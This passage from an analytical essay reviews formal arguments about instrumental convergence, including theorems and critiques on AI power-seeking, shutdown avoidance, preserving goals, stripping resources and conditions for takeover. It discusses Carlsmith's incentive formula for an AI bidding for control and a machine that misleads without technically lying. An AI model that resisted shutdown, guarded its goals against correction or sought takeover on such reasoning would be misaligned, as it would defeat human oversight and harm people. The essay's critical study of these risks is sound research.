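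The paper's most alarming claim is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their model doesn't represent other agents' interests, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Thorstad argues that the proofs give this conjecture almost no support. An agent whose goal is to save the whales also does better from a state with more POWER, but it needn't want to get rid of humanity. This seems a fair criticism of the inference, though the agent might still take resources that people needed for something else.

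Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already modelled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and allocates resources from a common pool, and some actions are possible only with certain resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. They use this model to examine what the agent does to a region it doesn't care about, such as the one where people live.

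Their answer depends on what they call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in a region that gives back whatever resources it uses and yields new ones as well. Building solar panels is their example, since the panels eventually pay back the energy that went into making them. They prove three theorems:

1. If a cheap lunch uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
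2. If the proceeds would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
3. Taking them remains optimal even if the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the region's state could matter to it.

A toy example, the Bit Universe, shows the mechanism. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and weights the regions by how much it cares about them. If a region it doesn't care about has ten usable bits, and the other regions contain at least ten 0s, every optimal strategy burns at least nine of the ten bits. If the agent does care about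 the region, it still burns some bits, sets others to 1, and leaves at most one 0.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful machine wouldn't ignore people just because there is so much energy elsewhere. The energy here would still be useful to it, so the machine would take both unless taking ours used more resources than it yielded. Similarly, they argue that it would trade with us only as long as trading got it more than force would.

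They describe their theorems as mathematically easy, and the conclusions do follow quickly from the assumptions. The conclusions depend most on the assumption that a cheap lunch exists in the region where people live. Whether one exists depends on how well people could defend themselves and how much stronger the machine is, and the model leaves both unspecified. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the consequences of its actions and is outside the universe it acts on. This second assumption makes the agent's own destruction awkward to represent. Tarsney observes that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis. The theorems are more useful as a list of the traits and abilities an agent would need before it had reason to strip the resources from a region it didn't care about.

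### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that the result doesn't require optimal policies, which no real machine finds in a complicated world. They consider any procedure whose decisions depend on adjustable parameters, such as the utilities of different outcomes, and ask whether rearranging the parameters would change its choice.

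The proof's example is a simplified Pac-Man game that ends when the agent is caught by a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. An agent that maximises utility lets the ghost catch it. If the 10 is swapped with either other number, the agent stays alive. Of the six ways to arrange the numbers, two lead the agent to let the ghost catch it and four lead it to survive.

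In general, a procedure is n-fold retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every parameter setting that leads it to choose from the first set has n rearrangements that lead it to choose from the second. The rearrangements must be among the settings under consideration, and no two of them may produce the same setting. At least n times as many settings then lead to the second set as to the first. For patient agents in Two Doors, the reward for A can be swapped with the reward for B, C or D, so n is 3.

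Maximisers are only one kind of agent that satisfies the condition. An agent that always picked the outcome with the lowest utility would also usually survive in Pac-Man, because the worst of the three endings is more often one of the two fruits than the ghost. So would an agent that ignored utilities and chose an ending at random. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that walked into the ghost under every setting, because that agent would not be retargetable. The tendency arises because there are more outcomes on one side and the agent's decision procedure can be steered towards them. It depends little on how well the agent serves its goal.

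The result depends heavily on what the parameters describe. Turner and Tadepalli consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an adventurer explores a temple full of traps, and suppose that the adventurer will die unless the first of its five possible actions is to climb down a ladder. A procedure that scores each action and takes the highest-scoring one chooses a fatal action under at least four times as many parameter settings as it chooses the ladder. A procedure that scores the situations the adventurer could end up in usually chooses the ladder, because the adventurer must be alive to reach nearly all of them.

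The same game shows how the condition relates to ability. DQN, an early deep-learning system, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards outside could make it leave. A better explorer might stay because a key in the room is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and would leave if the two rewards were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are better partly because designers can aim them at more outcomes, and that power-seeking tendencies will therefore grow as methods improve. The first claim is plausible, since a training method that could produce only one behaviour would be of little use. But the theorem counts all the ways the rewards could be arranged, and designers who can choose among them have reasons to avoid the ones that lead to trouble. Turner and Tadepalli accept that the results aren't worrying for an AI whose goals match people's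 interests.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine how training affects this count. Their central concept is the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour is optimal in all the states it visited during training. They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

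Suppose a trained agent enters an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down and the others don't. Rewards in states it never visited during training don't affect how well a goal fits that training, so rearranging them produces another compatible goal. Take a goal that makes shutdown optimal, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for the other state repeatedly, so with a high enough discount factor it now prefers to stay on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% when there are nine.

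Krakovna and Kramar need to assume that the agent learns a goal during training, and that every compatible goal is equally likely to be the one it learns. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent can't return from the new state to any state it knew from training.

Some of these assumptions matter more than they seem to. If rewards could be negative, for instance, an agent that expected only unpleasant states would have a reason to shut down at once. The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is harder to accept, and CoinRun is evidence against it. The agent there went to the end of the level, a simple feature that old and new levels share, rather than learning an arbitrary assignment of rewards to screens it had never seen. A goal that carries over in this way might or might not favour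 staying switched on, and the number of unfamiliar states wouldn't determine which.

### Turner's change of mind

When Turner finished these proofs, he took them as strong evidence of danger. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that a very intelligent AI would have reason to seize control of the world under most of the objectives people could write down for it. He estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

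Two years later, Turner had changed his mind about what the theorems show. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) writes that he "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", and in a footnote that links to both papers he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He blames his mistake on the idea that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, makes the system try to maximise reward. He thinks that reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network during training, and that the network may or may not end up with a goal that resembles reward.

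Turner's other objection is to counting itself. He quotes a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Of the vast number of functions that get every training problem right, the share that also get more than half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Someone counting functions would therefore have wrongly predicted that the network would memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data, so the fact that most of them have some property is no reason to expect it in a trained network. Turner is arguing against the claim that ordinary training will produce AIs that secretly scheme against people, but his objection also undermines the assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely.

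The proofs are still valid, but Turner no longer uses a count of reward functions to make predictions about trained networks. He did not, however, conclude that goal-directed machines would be safe. A commenter asked about training a system for a very long time on rewards for results, until it learned to pursue particular outcomes in all kinds of circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", because an AI trained for agency might well acquire it and might apply it broadly.

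## What randomly chosen goals predict about behaviour

A forecaster can't work out how probable an action is by counting reward functions without also deciding how likely each function is. Gallow does this for Sia, an imaginary superintelligence whose desires nobody has designed. He asks whether someone who knows nothing about those desires could still predict her choices better than chance. If she has n actions to choose from, an action is convergent in Gallow's minimal sense when the probability that she chooses it is greater than 1/n.

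A convergent action in this sense can still be very unlikely. Gallow says that if someone asked him for a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

### Leaving less to chance

Gallow gives every possible history of the world a score for how well it satisfies Sia. The scores are independent, all have the same expected value, and are as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it.

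If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, these assumptions don't let us predict which she will prefer. She is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are and however uncertain their results.

With three or more actions, a bias appears. Suppose one action leads with certainty to a single history, while each of the other two is a coin toss between two other histories. If the scores follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the certain action about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. The value of a coin toss is the average of two scores, so it tends to be middling, which makes the certain action more often the best of the three and also more often the worst.

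Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each history it might lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for an action whose outcome is certain and about 0.71 for a coin toss. He proves that, with everything else fixed, Sia becomes more likely to choose an action as this number rises. But he also proves that in a single choice among n actions, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

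This bias doesn't clearly favour the goals on Bostrom's list. If Sia makes herself more intelligent, she can't know in advance what her improved self will choose, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Protecting a highly disruptive agent may also make history less predictable than destroying the agent would. Gallow accepts that a world without people might be easier to predict. But the outcome of a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they fought back, which Sia might find very hard to foresee.

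### More choices later

The other biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices, and Gallow considers two ways she might make them. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent assumes she will do whatever looks best to her at each later stage, and plans around that.

Sophisticated and resolute versions of Sia can behave very differently. In one of Gallow's cases, an infallible predictor has given Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back. She can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what it foresaw. A sophisticated Sia knows that she wouldn't hand one back if she learned the prediction, so she gives up the 90 and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia learns the prediction, hands back one paperclip as planned and ends up with 99.

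The resolute and sophisticated Sia agree in a simpler game, Take or Wait. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are n prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, and she doesn't mind waiting. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, which has probability 1/n. With ten prizes, she waits on the first day nine times in ten. The resolute Sia reaches this result by choosing among ten plans, nine of which begin by waiting, while the sophisticated Sia reaches it by comparing the first prize with the best of the remaining nine.

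A forecaster can therefore be 90% confident that Sia will wait without knowing which prize she will end up with. She already knows which one she wants, and it probably comes later. If she waits, it is to get that prize, not because she values having nine more to choose from.

The prediction also depends on her losing almost nothing by waiting. If each prize's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each day of waiting subtracts 0.1 from what she gets, the chance that she takes the first prize rises from 10% to about 41%.

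Gallow finds that Sia has a related bias towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she will soon choose between a and b, but could first change her desires so that she would be certain to choose a. If she cares only about which one she gets, the change can't help her, because she would choose a anyway if she preferred it and would lose b if she preferred that. If she also cares about whether her desires change, getting a with her old desires and getting a with new ones are separate outcomes. Keeping her desires then leaves her two outcomes to choose from, while changing them leaves one. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

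Some agents would not try to preserve their desires, such as one whose only goal is to press a button that would give it a different goal. Even so, Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He notes that an agent biased towards preserving its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them.

### Russian roulette

An agent that favours having more choices later need not favour staying alive. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can either end the game alive or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again.

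If Sia can play at most five rounds, she has six plans, from playing none to playing all five. Gallow supposes that a resolute Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, which gives her a five in six chance of pulling the trigger at least once and about a one in three chance of dying. A sophisticated Sia is more cautious, but Gallow says she is still more likely to play than to take the safe option. She is biased towards actions that might give her more choices, even if they might also leave her with none.

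Treating the plans as equally likely ignores Gallow's first bias, which favours the safe plan because its result is certain. The example also depends on survival being no better for Sia's goals, on average, than death. This follows when every history gets an independent score, but it isn't true of most projects. An agent that wants to play chess or calculate digits of pi will nearly always achieve less if it dies early. The game shows that a bias towards open options doesn't by itself imply a bias towards survival, but it is little evidence about agents that have work to finish.

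Gallow is equally cautious about whether Sia would have more choices without humans. She might, because they couldn't threaten her, but she might have fewer, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. He concludes that the biases may give some reason to worry about superintelligent machines but that, contrary to Bostrom's suggestion, they don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

### Do these models include any way to gain power?

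A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of its examples includes an action like acquiring resources or improving technology. In Take or Wait, for instance, waiting doesn't make Sia any better at getting what she wants.

The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers and lasting a million steps. At each step Sia can make a small change to one of the numbers or improve her technology, which makes every later change ten times larger. The improvement makes her choices more effective but doesn't give her more of them. The commenter expected most random goals to favour improving the technology early.

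Gallow replied that he had proved results about every decision, not about particular examples. If Sia is resolute, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. He thought two biases affected plans for gaining power, in opposite directions. There may be more such plans, because an early step that opens up choices is the start of many plans, but they may also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's world.

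The commenter replied that comparing plans in pairs is the wrong test. Nearly all of the best plans can begin with better technology even if any one plan that begins that way is evenly matched with any one plan that doesn't. A forecaster wants to predict Sia's first action, so the comparison with 1/n should apply to first actions, not whole plans.

The commenter is right about what needs predicting, but the prediction depends on how the goals are randomly chosen. Suppose each action has a certain result, every first action leads to the same number of histories, and the histories' scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Sia's favourite history is then equally likely to follow any of the first actions. If there are n first actions, she chooses to improve technology with probability 1/n, even though doing so makes her later actions more effective.

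If an agent values similar outcomes similarly, better technology becomes much more attractive. Suppose Sia wants to set a dial as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. The dial starts at 0, and she has ten turns. On each turn she can leave it alone, move it up or down by 1, or upgrade it so that later moves are by 10. About 90% of the possible targets are more than 10 away from the start, and upgrading gets her closer to every one of them.

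Most goals that people can describe are more like the dial. Gallow's independence assumption removes much of the reason for wanting better tools. His results are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that agents with recognisable goals would improve their technology or gather resources.

### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney responds partly to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He asks what holds for every distribution that meets his conditions for a random goal, without assuming independence.

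In Tarsney's model, a lottery lists the probability of each possible final outcome. Each strategy an agent could follow produces one lottery, so each branch of a decision tree offers a set of them. Roughly, a branch gives more power if it offers a larger set. Tarsney defines "larger" precisely in four ways and proves how strongly each definition predicts the choice between two branches. Convergence is weak if an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful branch as the other, strict if it is more likely to choose it, and absolute if it chooses it with probability 1.

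| What makes a branch more powerful | Strongest convergence that always holds |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it offers all the other branch's lotteries, and more | Strict |
| Interiority: it offers those lotteries and every small variation on them | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion: inclusion holds once some outcomes swap labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority: interiority holds once some outcomes swap labels | Strict |

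The version of Two Doors with room B behind both doors was a case of inclusion, because the right door also led to C and D.

As an example of interiority, suppose an agent chooses between two branches that can lead to the same three outcomes. The first branch gives each outcome a probability of 1/3 whatever the agent does. The second lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes takes the second branch.

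Gallow had remarked that power is trivially useful if agents give up nothing to get it. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will give up for power. If an agent in the last example rates the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, it expects 0.625 from the second branch and 0.5 from the first. It would accept up to a 20% risk of its worst outcome to reach the second branch instead of the first.

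Tarsney admits that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because nearly every action closes off something that another would have left open. The permuted relations cover more cases. They ignore which particular outcomes a branch offers, as a measure of power must if nobody knows what the agent wants. But permuted inclusion guarantees very little, as Tarsney shows with three outcomes:

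| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose the first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose the second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the only lottery above into one of the two below, so going down gives more power. Outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so it can't affect the choice. The lottery above gives outcome 1 a higher probability than either lottery below does, and lowers the probability of outcome 2 by the same amount. Agents therefore go up if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if they prefer outcome 2. The extra lottery below is useful only to agents that would have gone down without it. Since a random goal is equally likely to have either preference, agents take the more powerful branch only half the time.

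The guarantees are even weaker in Gallow's grand-world decisions, where no two actions can lead to the same outcome. One branch therefore can't include the other's lotteries, and neither form of interiority can hold. Permuted inclusion can still hold, but it guarantees only that agents are at least as likely to choose the more powerful branch as the other.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

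None of the four relations can rank every pair of branches. Tarsney proves that no other definition of power could rank every pair and still predict what agents with randomly chosen goals choose. His proof uses two branches that appeal to different kinds of agent.

With four outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other branch lets it raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the best expected utility each of two agents can get from each branch.

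| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If nearly all agents are happy with almost any outcome, nearly all will take the first branch to avoid the one bad outcome, whereas if nearly all are happy with almost none, nearly all will take the second for a better chance of the good one. Either assumption is consistent with not knowing which outcomes an agent likes, so no fixed ranking of the branches, including a tie, is right for both populations. If the values of the four outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, agents split exactly evenly between the branches. POWER can rank every pair of states, but only after someone has chosen which reward functions to average over.

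An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it might gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to make any outcome certain. Suppose an agent with no influence faces an equal chance of each of the four outcomes. It can bid for control, which will bring its favourite outcome if the bid succeeds and its least favourite if it fails. The easy-to-please agent should try if its chance of success is above 75%, and the hard-to-please agent if its chance is above 25%. The threshold for every other goal lies between these. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the agent wants when the chance of success is 50%, but can predict that every agent with any preference among the outcomes will try when it is above 75%.

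Tarsney notes that an agent may still decline near-absolute power if its prospects are already very good or if the drawbacks of seeking power are too great. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much less about AIs in a world like today's, where even the strongest have rivals. Seeking power in such a world is risky and may mean giving up things such as a quiet private life.

One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way.

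Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals. But he points out that if the first superintelligent agent had even a 50% chance of seeking power, that would be more than enough reason to worry.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that this kind of worry needs a much stronger premise than the theorems supply. He calls this premise Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. It isn't enough to show that power would be useful to many agents, or even that they would pursue some of it.

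An agent could have an undesirable goal without being anywhere near dangerous. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about what happens to people, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm to them.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he expects such mistakes to become narrower and rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He thinks language models' grasp of moral reasons supports this view.

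He then accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. Their clearest results concern agents avoiding shutdown. Proponents of the usual argument cite shutdown avoidance to answer the objection that people could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over. These proponents already assume that the machine is trying to take over, so shutdown avoidance can't also be the evidence that it would.

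This objection is right about the usual argument, but a machine that wants to finish a task may also try to avoid shutdown by taking control from anyone able to switch it off. Thorstad grants that shutdown avoidance would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether they would see it that way depends on how many people could stop them and whether they had gentler ways of staying on, such as being useful, and the theorems don't address either factor.

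Thorstad's more fundamental objection is that rearranging an agent's goals is "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent on the map with a left room, a right room and a shutdown state values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It shuts down because it acts on the values it has, even though it would do something else under most rearrangements of them. The rearrangements could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them, perhaps after slightly different training. Thorstad finds this implausible for an agent that has learned its values from reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

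Counting possible goals is a reasonable starting point before anyone knows how an agent was trained, but developers know a great deal about how they train their systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith repeats a comparison he first heard from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. Carlsmith adds that the worry about AI is that developers may not be able to select a machine's motives as accurately as carmakers arrange parts. He regards whether they can as an open empirical question.

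A better reply to Thorstad is to start from the kinds of goals developers are trying to build, rather than from random goals, and ask what else would have to be true for power-seeking to be worthwhile.

### Carlsmith's account of incentives

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out conditions that an AI must meet before it would rationally try to take over the world. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and its search for plans must include ways of taking over. It must also care about some result in the world that is far enough off for power to be useful. For example, an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if doing so would take longer than that.

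Carlsmith expects companies to build machines that meet most of these conditions, because a machine that can run a business or carry out a science experiment has to plan and care about results. He is less sure how far ahead such machines will look. Some commercial tasks last for years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the whole future.

The remaining condition is that taking over must be better, by the AI's own standards, than the best alternative. In a later essay, Carlsmith says that his own earlier work left this part too vague. An AI may have some incentive to seek power and still have stronger reasons not to. Written as a formula, his comparison is roughly that the AI makes the attempt if

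p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Here p is the probability of success. A, which he calls ambition, is how much the AI values what it would have after succeeding, and I, inhibition, is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. F is how bad failure would be, and S is how satisfied the AI would be with its best alternative.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under a false name. Suppose she values that life at 100, less 40 for the lying and stealing, getting caught at −60 and her present job at 15. The attempt is worth 0 to her, which is less than her job, so she stays honest. If her chance of success were 70%, the attempt would be worth 24 and she would steal, unless a pay rise had made her job worth more. She would also steal at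 even odds if she had no scruples, since the attempt would then be worth 20.

The same comparison explains why the classic arguments rely so heavily on a machine that could take over very easily and in many ways. If p is close to 1, the machine can almost ignore the consequences of failure. It can probably also find a method that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, since it has many to choose from. For instance, a machine that follows a rule against lying may still be able to mislead people without saying anything it would classify as a lie. A then only has to exceed S slightly. Tarsney reached a similar conclusion about near-absolute power, but described the agent's motives in less detail.

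A more capable machine is less likely to fail whatever it wants, but Gallow's point that an action's downsides depend on the agent's desires still applies to inhibitions. A machine that objects to lying or killing can find a way to take over that avoids both, but one that objects to people losing control of their future has no acceptable way to take over. Thorstad therefore departs most from the classic arguments in his confidence that a well-trained agent would have values of this kind and act on them.

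Carlsmith also doubts that a machine able to take over easily would always want to. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift, but not want it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it. Someone who cares about making one paperclip and about spending the next week with their family might take over the world to make absolutely sure of the paperclip, but not if it meant a month away from home. Both examples are less persuasive if the machine is powerful enough to take the kingdom intact or bring its family along, but that assumes even greater abilities.

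If success is less certain, every term in the formula matters. The machine may also need help from other AIs with different goals, which would leave less of the world for its own goals. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent could take over alone if progress were fast enough. But he expects many slightly weaker AIs to exist by then, and some of them could help guard against it.

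Carlsmith sees more room for ordinary precautions with machines that can't take over easily. Societies limit crime by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly. Developers could likewise limit what an AI can do while shaping what it wants. Its motives would then need to be good enough only for the options it has. As those options grow, developers have to rely more on its motives.

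## Whether an agent that only keeps its options open would seek power

A household robot designed to keep its options open has a goal even when it has no task, and more control over its surroundings will usually serve that goal directly. On Carlsmith's account, an AI has a reason to take over only if it cares about some result far enough off for power to be useful, so a machine with no goal at all would have no such reason.

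### Power to spend and power to keep

An agent with a task is like someone who saves for years and then spends nearly all the money on a house. In Two Doors, an agent that wants room B goes right, enters B and gives up the other three rooms, which are of no more use to it. An empowerment maximiser that can wait at the junction never leaves it, like a miser who never buys a house because the purchase would empty the account.

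These agents also differ over being switched off. Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists because it has games to play. If its designers had asked for only a hundred games, it might not resist after the hundredth, although Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips suggests we shouldn't count on that. An empowerment maximiser has no task to finish, and being off always gives it a score of zero, so its reason to avoid being switched off doesn't weaken over time.

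On the other hand, an agent that values options for their own sake has some reason not to use its power. If it controlled a town's only reservoir, it wouldn't drain the water to cool its computers unless doing so opened more options than it closed. But it wouldn't want the town to drain the reservoir either, so people would have to worry mainly about getting back the things it controlled.

How much such a machine would risk for more options depends on how it measures them. Suppose it can reliably bring about 1,000 outcomes. A bid for control would raise this to 1,000,000 if it succeeded, but people would switch the machine off if it failed. A machine that simply counted outcomes would make the bid if its chance of success was above about one in a thousand. A machine that measured them in bits, as empowerment does, would be choosing between a guaranteed 10 bits and a chance of 20, so it would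 need better than even odds. Empowerment therefore makes a machine fairly cautious if it can already bring about many outcomes. But if the machine expected people to switch it off anyway, it would make the bid however small its chance of success.

Empowerment also has an upper limit. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences the agent can choose from, or of the number of readings its sensors can tell apart. A robot with four actions that looks three steps ahead has 64 sequences, so it can never score above 6 bits. Once every sequence reliably leads to a different reading, controlling more of its surroundings would not raise its score. Weak actuators therefore limit how much power the robot has reason to seek, as well as how much it can get. But if the robot can fit itself with a second arm, and its objective counts what that arm can do, it can raise the limit and has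 a reason to do so.

A short planning horizon limits power-seeking in a similar way. The controller that balanced a pole looked about 0.6 seconds ahead, so a plan that took hours to work couldn't have raised its score. A machine with a short horizon might still gain more and more control if each small step immediately gave it more options. But it wouldn't accept a loss now for a gain next week, as most serious bids for power require. The worrying case is therefore a machine that plans far ahead and has strong actuators. Similarly, Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

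### Control before intelligence

In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, an interview about his 2013 paper on causal entropic forces, Wissner-Gross says he thinks a machine's intelligence may emerge from "the effort of trying to take control of the world", meaning control of as many possible futures as the machine can reach. This reverses the usual order of events in films, where engineers build a very intelligent machine and it then decides to take over the world.

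He also expects such machines to resist confinement, and suggests that we could define general intelligence as the result of a process that tries to avoid being boxed in. His example is an early simulation in which an agent on a pogo stick found a pattern of pushes that broke the simulation. He compares this to an AI trying to break out of its box.

The point about confinement follows from the objective if the machine's calculation includes the world outside the box. The particle in Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper settled in the middle of its box because the simulation contained nothing beyond the walls. The pogo-stick agent presumably didn't model an outside world either. A program that searches through many patterns of movement will sometimes find one that the simulator can't handle, whatever its objective.

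The case for putting control before intelligence is weaker. Pushing an object towards varied futures requires predicting those futures, and in the simulations the researchers' software made the predictions. Wissner-Gross also cites Go, saying that the best programs choose the move that preserves the largest fraction of possible wins. But those programs count wins, so they have a definite goal. A program that tried to keep as many board positions open as possible would have no reason to prefer the positions in which it won.

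Wissner-Gross told io9 that he had no general answer to whether these machines would be hostile, and he described examples on both sides. Automated trading systems compete for scarce resources and have become largely indifferent to the human economy around them. But in his simulation of two discs pulling a string, the discs cooperated because doing so gave each of them more possible futures.

A household robot might be in the same position as the discs. If it can't charge itself or lift anything heavy, many of its options depend on people doing these things for it, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. This reason would last only as long as people added more to its options than they took away. A robot that learned to charge itself would need them less.

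### What universal AI maximises

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, also argue that intelligence leads an agent to pursue options. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives each one a probability, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them.

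Self-AIXI, a later variant, replaces much of this planning with self-prediction. It keeps a collection of possible policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. It then evaluates each action assuming it will keep behaving as this weighted mixture predicts.

Hayashi and Takahashi use a version of Self-AIXI with an extra term that compares the mixture, ζ, with the optimal policy, π\*. The term is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π\*‖ζ), which is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they differ. They intend it to nudge the mixture towards the optimum. Their new step is to interpret the term as part of variational empowerment, an approximation that researchers use when exact empowerment is too hard to calculate:

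variational empowerment = empowerment − the expected sum of D(π\*‖ζ) over the next k steps.

Empowerment depends on how much someone could infer about an agent's actions from their results. The approximation uses an imperfect guess about the actions, so it underestimates empowerment by an amount equal to the divergence. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and this gap disappears. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to match, also maximises empowerment. They add that power-seeking can therefore come from a drive for control as well as from the pursuit of reward.

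The conclusion about AIXI doesn't follow, because learning removes the shortfall without moving the agent to a state where empowerment itself is higher. Suppose room A is the best room in Two Doors. AIXI goes left, and Self-AIXI learns to predict that it will go left too, so the divergence falls to 0. By this argument the agent has now maximised its variational empowerment, yet it is about to shut itself in a room where its empowerment is 0 bits.

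The extra term isn't essential to Self-AIXI either. Hayashi and Takahashi give it a weight, λ, and setting λ to 0 gives the original agent. Earlier work had shown that this agent matches AIXI's performance in the long run under suitable conditions. Since the original agent works without the term, a result about the term can't show that the agent has a hidden drive.

To separate the two sources of power-seeking, Hayashi and Takahashi imagine a choice between two regions that yield the same short-term reward, one of which gives the agent more control. They say an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer more control because it could help the agent discover valuable strategies later. But an agent that cares about later reward has the same reason to prefer control, and this reason is the option value that economists described in the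 1970s.

The two agents behave differently only when the extra control will never be useful, in which case an agent with a genuine bonus for empowerment would still seek it and AIXI wouldn't. So the paper's warning is sound for machines whose designers add such a bonus, for instance to make them explore. As Hayashi and Takahashi say, it applies even if the machine's main goal is benign, such as scientific discovery. Their argument is purely theoretical and assumes unlimited computing power.

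### Two agents in a maze

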